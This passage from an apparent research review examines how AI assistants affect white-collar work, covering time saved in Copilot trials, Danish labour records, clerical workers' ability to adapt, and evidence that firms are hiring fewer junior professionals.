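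When the data step is added to the chain, AI gets all three steps right in 72 per cent of attempts (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and the average checking time rises to about 83 minutes. Handing over the data adds roughly eight minutes of checking but saves 30 minutes of work. AI therefore takes over a step that a person could do faster if it were a separate task. The example assumes that the data scientist can spot bad data from the finished report, which is often difficult.

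On this theory, AI saves the most work when the steps it can do are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues compare preparing a lecture, where research, examples and slides follow one another, with tutoring, where similar work is mixed with the student's questions. An analyst's email resembles tutoring because a client's question arrives between two stages of a forecast, and the analyst has to read it, decide what to do and check the reply before sending it. If an AI assistant handles each message separately, the analyst has to check its work each time.

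This protects the analysts somewhat from an email assistant but less from an agent. Fetching data, analysing them and drafting a report are consecutive steps that make up much of the job. In Demirer and colleagues' model, when firms can redraw jobs, a firm that once employed several skilled people for these steps may find it cheaper to employ one person, possibly less skilled, to supervise the AI doing them. As in the O-ring model, the change can come suddenly after years of small improvements in AI.

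To test the theory, they combined the O*NET task list with records of how people use Claude. They found that tasks done by AI tended to sit next to each other in an occupation's workflow. AI did a smaller share of the tasks in occupations whose exposed tasks were more scattered, even when the total number of exposed tasks was similar. AI was also more likely to do a given task in occupations where it did the neighbouring tasks. But the order of the tasks came from GPT, a language model, so the workflows are estimates of how people work. The results support the theory's account of which tasks go to AI, but they do not show that firms have merged jobs or cut staff.

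### Early signs from freelance work

Freelance markets may show such changes early, because a client can buy a single task without redesigning anyone's job. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) studied client requests in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork. Jobs that involved AI combined slightly more tasks than other jobs, and more often paired tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than for other jobs in the same category and month. These jobs look more like the broad role in Gans's radiology example than the narrow one.

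The report also gives each category's share of all Upwork job posts. If AI mainly replaced routine support, virtual assistance should have lost more ground than analysis:

| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and technical support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 3.96% | 3.80% | −4% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.39% | 3.20% | −6% |
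| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Data analysis and testing | 1.07% | 0.78% | −27% |

Data entry did lose share of posts, but data analysis lost slightly more, and virtual assistance lost little. One explanation is that freelance analysis is already separate from the client's other work, so a client can hand it to AI without breaking up a job. The work of an analyst employed by the company is harder to separate because the analyst also knows the company's history and managers. However, a category can lose share while its number of posts grows. Chin and colleagues caution that neither platform represents the whole labour market and that their comparisons are descriptive.

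### Which support staff lose

Clerical workers do not all face the same risk, because people with the same job title are good at different things. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated these differences from the careers and pay of Americans in a long-running survey. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. By these estimates, workers in only 2 per cent of occupations spend more than half their time on one kind of task, so almost every job combines different kinds.

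They then simulated what would happen if language models automated the tasks most exposed to them, many of which involve processing information. Office and administrative workers who specialised in those tasks left for their next-best occupation and took large pay cuts. Those who were better at dealing with customers and coordinating people stayed and earned more, because they could spend more of the week on what they did well. In this simulation, a secretary who is best at keeping records would lose income while a colleague who is best at calming angry clients would earn more, even though their exposure scores are identical.

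The largest gains went to people who had avoided office work because they were poor at processing information. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose as they entered and the record-keepers left. That rise alone does not show that AI was good for clerical workers, because the average excludes those it drove out. Similarly, bookkeeping clerks had higher average pay in 2018, but the clerks of 1980 may not have done well.

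Freund and Mann deliberately held the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks, so their simulation cannot show how many secretaries employers would want. It may also overstate how well secretaries who are good at coordination would do, because an AI assistant that books meetings takes over some of that work, and calming angry clients can fill a secretary's week only if there are enough of them.

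### Who could find other work

How much harm a lost job does depends on what the worker can do next. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks 356 occupations, covering 95.9 per cent of the American workforce, by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Its index gives equal weight to four things: savings, how well the workers' skills suit other growing occupations, how many jobs there are where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. The paper compares this index with the exposure ratings in Eloundou et al. (2023).

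Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median on the index. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, were in occupations that scored in the bottom quarter. About five million of these worked in three occupations: general office clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, and medical secretaries.

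| Occupation | Exposure | Ability to adapt (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

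Office clerks and financial analysts have the same AI exposure score, but analysts rank near the top of an index of workers' capacity to adapt to job loss, and clerks rank near the bottom. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that women make up 86 per cent of the 6.1 million workers with high exposure and low capacity to adapt. Their share of the local workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrators and there are few other large employers for a secretary who loses a university job.

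The index does not estimate anyone's chance of losing a job, and it averages across workers in the same occupation whose circumstances differ widely. A secretary with a paid-off mortgage and a well-paid partner may cope better than an analyst with debts. Research on displaced workers is also more mixed than the ranking implies. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which workers with a bachelor's degree took a 20 per cent pay cut after losing a job, compared with 3 per cent for those who had not finished high school. Analysts may find new jobs more easily than secretaries but lose more pay.

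The secretaries' prospects would worsen if many employers cut the same jobs at once. The index accounts for projected job growth in other occupations, but not for many displaced clerical workers applying for the same vacancies. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which has little exposure to AI. If many former clerks moved into it, child care workers could face new competition even though AI had taken over none of their tasks.

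## What happens to the time assistants save

If the company leaves email and scheduling with its analysts, each gains two hours a week. The third condition of the argument about assistants is that professionals turn saved time into output that someone will pay for. They might instead go home earlier, answer more email or check the assistant's drafts. Laboratory experiments can't settle this because they only time people on a single task, but several studies have now followed office workers in their own jobs.

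### The Copilot experiment

The closest match to the 20 analysts is an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. It can summarise a chain of messages, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot, and Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the random assignment for six months. Nobody had to use the tool. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in the result, but Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over what they reported.

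Microsoft's software logged when each worker opened an email, joined a meeting or edited a document, so the researchers did not have to ask people how much time they had saved. Before the experiment, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than twice as long as the analysts in the running example spend on email and scheduling together.

In the latest version of their paper, Dillon and colleagues found that workers who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. They detected no change in the number or mix of tasks these workers did.

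The two hours apply only to people who used the tool. Across everyone who was offered Copilot, including those who ignored it, the saving was about 1.4 hours a week, or 12 per cent of email time, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. Researchers can't find the effect of using a tool by simply comparing users with non-users, because people who choose to use it may have had more email to begin with. They start instead from the two random groups:

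effect of using the tool = effect of being offered it ÷ difference between the groups in the share who used it

About 80 per cent of the workers offered Copilot used it, and some workers who weren't offered it got a licence anyway. If use differed by about 70 percentage points between the two groups, dividing 1.4 hours by 0.7 gives two hours.

The estimated time saved depends on who counts as a user. The May 2025 version of the paper counted only people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and reported a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. This probably overstates what these regular users saved, because the calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing.

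A manager deciding how many analysts to employ needs the smaller figure, because some analysts will hardly use their licences. A company that buys 20 licences can expect to save about 28 hours a week, not 40, and some of those hours fall outside the working day. In the May version, being offered Copilot reduced email by 1.3 hours a week, including 18 minutes outside regular hours. If the same proportion holds, the 20 analysts save about 21 or 22 hours during the working day, little more than half of one full-time job. The company could use the other hours to replace an analyst only if the remaining analysts went back to answering email in the evening.

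### Where the daytime hours went

The analysts' jobs depend mainly on what happens to the time saved during the day, and the experiment provides less evidence about this. Regular Copilot users replied to roughly 14 email conversations a week, about as many as before. This is some evidence against Newport's fear that AI would fill the saved time with more messages, although the count excludes chat messages and doesn't measure the length of each exchange.

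Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any email. The term overstates what was measured, because the data don't show whether an analyst spent such a block working on a forecast, sitting in a meeting or reading the news.

The workers did not clearly write more either. The 2,525 who regularly used Word completed an average of 0.76 documents a week each, and the estimated effect of being offered Copilot ranged from a fall of about 2 per cent to a rise of about 10 per cent. Two saved hours a week would allow only about 5 per cent more work, and the experiment could easily have missed an increase that small. The researchers also did not analyse work in spreadsheets, where an analyst would probably build a forecast, and they never saw the content of anyone's work,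 so they could not have found out whether the analysts' forecasts improved.

The clearest sign of a change in document work was that regular users finished documents edited by several people in about a quarter less time. These documents took 12 days on average from creation to completion, but that includes nights, weekends and waiting for colleagues, so finishing three days sooner doesn't mean people did three days' less work.

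### Why meetings stayed the same length

Participants used Copilot most often in video meetings, yet they spent as long in meetings as before, about 5.2 hours a week. One possible reason is that better meetings are worth having more often. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, hypothesizes that workers might hold more brainstorming sessions once software takes the notes. Total meeting hours would stay the same if the extra sessions took up all the time saved, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

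The other possible reason is that nobody can shorten a meeting alone. An analyst can get through email faster without asking anyone, but needs everyone's agreement to end the Monday meeting after 20 minutes. Dillon and colleagues find more support for this explanation. The time workers spent in recurring meetings did not change, though one might expect a change if they were using meetings differently. Workers with Copilot were more likely to arrive late or leave early, which a person can do alone, but only by half a percentage point.

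Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot to coordinate with. Workers whose colleagues had more licences did not change their habits significantly more, but even in that group only 37 per cent of close colleagues had the tool on average. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a company gives an assistant to a whole department and then redesigns the department's work.

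The study by Dillon and colleagues can't measure the effect on headcount either, because it compared workers with and without Copilot at the same firm. If a firm had decided to employ fewer people in a department, the decision would have affected both groups. Copilot was also an early tool, and workers with access used it in only 41 per cent of weeks on average, with firm averages ranging from 6 to 75 per cent. A better assistant at a firm that trained its staff might save considerably more time.

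### A trial in a British government department

Microsoft's logs record time but not the quality of the work. Britain's Department for Business and Trade asked its staff about both in a trial described in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave 1,000 staff Copilot from October to December 2024. About 70 per cent had volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. For one week in November, participants kept a diary of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without help.

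The evaluators counted all the time spent on a task as lost if the user threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, an official who spent 20 minutes generating a picture for a presentation that would otherwise have had none would be counted as losing 20 minutes. This rule is sensible for a study of saved time, because a tool that makes new tasks easy can also make people busier.

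Most uses of Copilot saved a little time, and writing tasks saved the most. But scheduling took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot, and generating images took about 30 minutes longer, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The scheduling figure counts against the claim that assistants schedule well, but it comes from only 14 recorded tasks.

The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. The department had no comparison group for measuring the effect on output, it interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot, and only 300 participants returned usable diaries, 82 per cent of whom were volunteers. Participants also used Copilot only about once per working day on average, so colleagues would have had trouble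 noticing even a real gain. Satisfaction with the tool is a poor measure of output, since 72 per cent of those who returned diaries were satisfied despite the lack of evidence for a productivity gain.

Larger British trials of Copilot reported how much time it saved. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* gives an average of 26 minutes a day for 20,000 civil servants across 12 departments and agencies. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports 19 minutes a day for 3,549 office staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, 73 per cent of whom said the quality of their work had improved. Neither figure shows what the staff did with the time.

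### Danish workers two years after ChatGPT

Researchers need to follow people for longer to see whether saved time affects pay or employment. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys about chatbots to official records of each worker's earnings and hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). They chose 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountants, legal professionals, software developers and office clerks. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the late 2024 survey, out of 115,000 invited.

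The average time saving was 3 per cent. In a 40-hour week that is 1.2 hours, at the lower end of the range from the other studies:

| Study | Work covered | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | all tasks, any chatbot | 1.2 hours |
| Collab365 Spaces on the Copilot experiment, everyone offered it | email | 1.4 hours |
| Markson on the Department for Work and Pensions | all tasks, Copilot | 1.6 hours |
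| Dillon and colleagues, workers who used Copilot | email | 2 hours |
| IDM on the cross-government trial | all tasks, Copilot | 2.2 hours |

Two hours a week is therefore a realistic saving for an analyst who uses the assistant, but somewhat high as an average for the team.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the revised paper on the Danish survey, reports that 85 per cent of chatbot users moved saved time to other tasks. About 30 per cent spent more time on the tasks they had sped up, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. The answers overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that professionals keep working in the time they save, but the "other tasks" could be complex, such as a forecast, or routine, such as an expense claim.

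Workers spend some of the saved time on work that AI creates. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17 per cent at workplaces that promoted them. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of these tasks and found that about 42 per cent involved producing content with AI, 35 per cent involved reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26 per cent involved fitting it into the workplace. Lawyers wrote policies on how colleagues may use AI, and teachers looked for homework that AI had written. Chatbots also created extra work for one in ten teachers who had never used one.

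Checking also appears to be spreading in American companies. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, found that they increasingly ask professional and technical workers to oversee AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. Some of this oversight takes skill, such as working out why a result is wrong, and some is tedious reading. Checking keeps people busy, but a client who wants a sales forecast is not paying for the hour an analyst spent correcting the assistant. That hour is a cost of using AI, and the company will want to reduce it as the models improve.

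### What the Danish records can rule out

Despite this reorganisation, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The confidence intervals in the 2025 version rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Those in the revised version, which has records up to December 2024, rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported large gains, were paid no more for it.

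The Danish data show no detectable effect on hours, which is compatible with the drop in evening work in the Copilot experiment. The Danish figures come from a register that the tax authorities compile from employers' records, and employers have little reason to report that someone has stopped answering email in the evening.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't, and found that employment, hiring and departures changed in the same way at both. If companies had been replacing large numbers of professionals with chatbots, the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use should have shrunk relative to the others.

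This comparison is much less informative about a saving as small as 3 per cent. Even at workplaces with no policy, tools or training, about 41 per cent of workers had used chatbots for work, so the two groups of workplaces probably differed in time saved by less than 3 per cent, and perhaps by less than 2 per cent. Even if employers had cut an hour of paid work for every extra hour saved, the fall in employment might have been too small to detect, though a 2 per cent fall would be 20 jobs among 1,000 analysts.

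Humlum and Vestergaard also could not check whether the companies sold more, because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022, before most workers had heard of ChatGPT. Flat pay suggests that employers did not pass on much of any gain to workers. They may have kept it as profit, or the gain may have been small.

### When extra work reaches customers

The third condition is that someone buys the extra output, which is easier to study in firms than in workers' diaries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025) examined firms' use of AI from 2010 to 2023. It found that firms wanted less labour for the tasks most exposed to AI, but the net effect on employment was small because workers moved their effort to tasks that AI did not do, and firms that became more productive grew and hired more people.

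In Hampole and her colleagues' theory, it matters how unevenly AI affects the tasks in a job. Suppose AI can do a quarter of the work in each of two jobs. In the first, it does all the email and nothing else, so the worker can move to the other three quarters. In the second, it does a quarter of every task, so the worker has no untouched task to move to. An analyst with an email assistant is like the first worker, which is encouraging. But most of the period the researchers studied came before chatbots, when firms used AI mainly for prediction and classification. A growing firm may also take customers from its rivals, whose analysts then have less to do.

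Extra work can also fail to reach customers. If a tool stronger than an email assistant let a company's developers write twice as much code, somebody would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Goldratt's theory of constraints predicts that unless those steps also sped up, most of the extra code would wait in a queue and the company would release little more software than before. Any extra releases would bring in money only if customers wanted them.

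The analysts would face the same problem on a smaller scale. With two more hours each, they might produce another report a week, but the finance director has no more time to read it. Writing unread reports would keep them busy but give the company no lasting reason to pay 20 analysts.

### Which uses of saved time have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence is that workers use the saved time to work less in the evening, because it comes from random assignment and logged behaviour. There is also good evidence that they do more of the same work and take on new checking tasks, although it comes mostly from their own accounts. None of these uses of the time gives a company much reason to keep an analyst it doesn't otherwise need.

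Professionals may use the time they save to do better expert work, but this remains an assumption. None of these studies measured whether professionals with an assistant gave better advice or made better forecasts, and neither the Copilot experiment nor the Danish records would have shown an improvement that employers did not reward. There is also no direct evidence for the opposite assumption, that employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. The savings are only one or two hours a week, so either assumption could be true without showing up in the data.

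## Whether firms are hiring fewer junior professionals

When analysts save an average of two hours a week, the newest can save much more. Suppose four of the company's 20 analysts are in their first two years, and each spends 24 hours a week summarising documents, taking notes in meetings and filling in standard slides. An AI assistant that halved this time would save them 48 hours a week in total, more than the hours of one full-time job. The company could then employ one fewer junior analyst without dismissing anyone, by not hiring a replacement when one of the four moved up to a senior post.

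The argument about assistants therefore needs its fourth condition, that firms do not hire junior professionals mainly for routine work. The risk to juniors' jobs depends on what the assistant does. If it handled only email and scheduling and saved each of four juniors two hours a week, the total would be eight hours, a fifth of one job.

### How beginners learn the expert part

In many professions, beginners do the simpler parts of complex work and learn the harder parts along the way. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, cite debugging code and reviewing legal documents, which are routine but take concentration. A junior lawyer who reads 200 contracts to find one clause also learns what a badly drafted contract looks like. If software finds the clause, the firm no longer needs to pay anyone to read the contracts, but it still needs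 a senior lawyer to advise the client.

Hiring fewer beginners reduces the number of experienced staff only after a delay. Suppose the company normally hires two junior analysts a year, each takes two years to become experienced, and two experienced analysts leave every year. If it starts hiring only one junior a year, it still has 16 experienced analysts two years later, because the juniors it hired earlier have replaced those who left. After that it loses one a year, and after ten years it has eight. It could recruit experienced analysts from other companies, but only if those companies are still training them.

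Training could suffer even if the number of junior jobs stayed the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices work beside an expert and pick up tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down. Each novice ends up as skilled as the expert. If the best analyst in the country runs a project with four juniors and AI takes over half of the juniors' work, that analyst needs only two of them. The other two go to less able analysts, for whom hiring was not worthwhile before. Output rises at first, but fewer people learn from the best analyst, so the next generation is less skilled than it would have been.

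Juniors would pay to keep those places, since they would earn more later. But Ide assumes that they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills they don't yet have, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. They exchange their labour for training, and AI makes that labour less valuable.

The result reverses if AI also saves enough of the expert's time. If the best analyst could supervise three projects, each with two juniors, six people would learn from that analyst instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits a loss of places for juniors than a gain, but researchers have not yet tracked which mentors young workers get.

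Juniors with AI might also take on harder work sooner, a possibility that Hosseini and Lichtinger include in their theory. Experiments have generally found that AI raises the productivity of less experienced workers most. If AI summarises documents, juniors have less of that work to do. If it speeds up their other tasks, the firm needs fewer juniors for the same output. But if it narrows the gap in ability between juniors and seniors, the firm can give juniors some of the forecasts that only seniors used to make. In the theory, only this last change increases demand for juniors.

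Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that firms adopting AI gave juniors more senior work. They used a language model to match a sample of job postings to the O*NET list of tasks. At firms that had adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in junior postings after 2023, but senior tasks did not become measurably more common in them. Promotions of juniors rose only slightly. A manager can give juniors harder work without rewriting the job posting, so this method may have missed some of the change.

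Firms are rewriting junior jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American job postings by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could speed up. The average score fell during 2023 and partly recovered afterwards. From the third quarter of 2023, 52 per cent of the decline came from a shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs, and 39 per cent came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Among senior postings, the shift in hiring accounted for 71 per cent of the decline. The two causes contributed more equally among junior postings, so a graduate may find fewer openings in exposed fields and different work in the openings that remain.

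### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The study uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. Its August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026.

They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings by Eloundou and her colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent, and in the most exposed group by about 4 per cent, so they saw no economy-wide displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three:

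0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, American firms have hired fewer people of all ages, and fewer people have left their jobs. Among young people, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. More young people would have left the highly exposed occupations if firms had been dismissing them. Hiring fell further in the exposed occupations.

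Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them from those where they mostly work on it with Claude. Occupations with one standard deviation more automating use had about 10 per cent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, and about 4 per cent lower among those aged 26 to 30. Collaborative use had no significant link with employment among young people, and a small positive link with employment among workers in their forties. An analyst who edits an assistant's drafts is arguably collaborating with it, so the result is mildly reassuring about assistants.

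If exposed occupations had run short of young applicants, employers would probably have raised starting pay to attract them, but starting pay among young new hires showed no obvious relation to exposure. However, the records cover only base pay, not bonuses or shares.

### Education and the size of the gap

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not present their results as the effect of AI, and one of their main reservations concerns education. In the sample of firms they could follow from 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 per cent relative to the least exposed fifth. After they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall was 9 per cent and only marginally significant. In a sample that started in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the fall from 19 to 6 per cent, which was no longer significant.

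It isn't obvious which figure is better. Language models are good at applying knowledge people learn from books and courses, so a comparison that removes the influence of education may also remove part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic harmed students' education, or demand for graduates weakened for some reason other than AI, the smaller figure is more accurate.

In the payroll data, young people's employment fell overall in occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, but it differed little between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The difference was much clearer in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent have degrees. The data are therefore weaker evidence about knowledge workers such as analysts and lawyers than the headline figure implies.

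The gap is also much larger in the ADP payroll records than in the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 per cent behind that in the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but only 2 per cent behind in the survey. The margin of error for the survey figure ran from a fall of 5.5 per cent to a rise of 1.1 per cent. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, so its records may miss young people who moved to smaller employers. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 per cent.

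### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Other researchers doubt that AI started the decline. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet attribute it mainly to the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. Junior and senior job postings had been falling together since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. If companies had been replacing beginners with AI, junior postings would probably have fallen later and further than senior ones.

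Frank and colleagues found an early decline among graduates too, whom unemployment insurance records can miss. In about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered highly exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference appeared months or even a year before ChatGPT. The researchers then used university syllabuses to measure how much each graduate's studies overlapped with the abilities of language models. After ChatGPT, graduates with more overlap found their first jobs sooner, and those who entered highly exposed occupations started on higher pay. This suggests that AI has not made such an education worthless, although the analysis leaves out anyone who had not found a job within three years.

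Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones. They disagree with Iscenko and Curto Millet about this pattern but agree about the timing. The gap began to open in 2021–22, and its trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Occupations that suited remote work before the pandemic accounted for the gap. One possible reason is that beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home.

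Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested both explanations. Their 18 per cent estimate barely changed when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and fell to about 15 per cent when they controlled for remote work. However, their measure of interest-rate sensitivity mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected consultancies and software companies.

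They acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging, and they measured by how much. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on their peers between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, then lost about 30. A correction of pandemic hiring can explain the first 13 points of that loss, up to late 2022, which only undid the pandemic boom. It can't explain the other 17, which took young workers below where they had started relative to their peers, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked.

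*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses records that link employers to their workers to compare industries more and less exposed to AI within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. At that upper limit, they would account for about three of the 12 percentage points, leaving nine for AI, remote work and other causes.

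Tucker found that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, although some estimates also showed earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. An immediate drop is surprising if companies were replacing juniors with ChatGPT, because few had yet learned to use it. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered because it is a percentage of the workforce, which had shrunk. A company with 100 young workers that hires 40 a year has the same hiring rate as one with 88 that hires about 35.

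### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't gives more direct evidence than comparing occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger made this comparison using LinkedIn résumés and job postings from about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its work. By March 2025 about 10,400 firms had done so, which was less than 4 per cent of the firms, but these adopters employed 16 per cent of the workers.

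Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters slowed their hiring, as in the payroll data. Fewer juniors left the adopters too, but the drop in hiring was much larger.

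The early start weakens this evidence too, because many of these firms had barely begun to use AI in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those employers were too optimistic about AI, junior hiring could recover. When Hosseini and Lichtinger measured from the date of each firm's first such advertisement instead, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. That timing is more consistent with AI as the cause, though a firm that reorganises around AI may also be changing in other ways.

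The best causal evidence comes from programming. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 multinational firms. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub and reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules they had set before Copilot existed. These reviews bring together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software at a large firm. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to how many people they planned to hire.

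A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still awaiting review. The average firm had been hiring about 55 technical workers a quarter, and after a review it hired about 51. Most reviews did not change whether a firm had Copilot, so Raymond and Dillon attributed the whole drop to the firms that adopted it because of the review. They estimated that hiring at those firms fell by 29 per cent, to about 39 a quarter. This assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. In support of that assumption, reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals.

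Beginners bore almost all of the adjustment. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 per cent, while firms hired as many experienced engineers as before and chose people with about 1.3 years more experience. Departures did not rise. Consistent with this, Borri and colleagues found that companies exposed to agents advertised fewer jobs below the senior level.

The jobs at risk were both junior and code-intensive. Raymond and Dillon used old job descriptions to measure how much coding each role involved. Junior hiring fell in the roles with the most coding, with no clear change in other junior technical roles. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical hires went into code-intensive roles. They estimate that Copilot adoption reduced this share to 52 per cent.

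These results also count against the hope that AI will help juniors by making them more productive. Copilot may well have helped beginners most with each piece of code, but employers responded by hiring fewer of them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026), a paper on how software engineers develop, cites the Bank of Korea's explanation that firms find it hard to cut current employees' pay, so they cut hiring instead.

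### Graduates looking for work

People aged 22 to 25 have become less likely to start jobs in occupations exposed to AI, according to Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The rate at which young people started these jobs was on average 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They found no such fall among workers over 25. Unemployment among young workers in the exposed occupations was flat.

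According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why...*, when McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026, unemployment had still not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. But McCrory did note that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the same survey to study the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that AI might only now be common enough at work to affect graduates, and that any harm to their employment would show up first in June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market. In earlier years, unemployment among young graduates was nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

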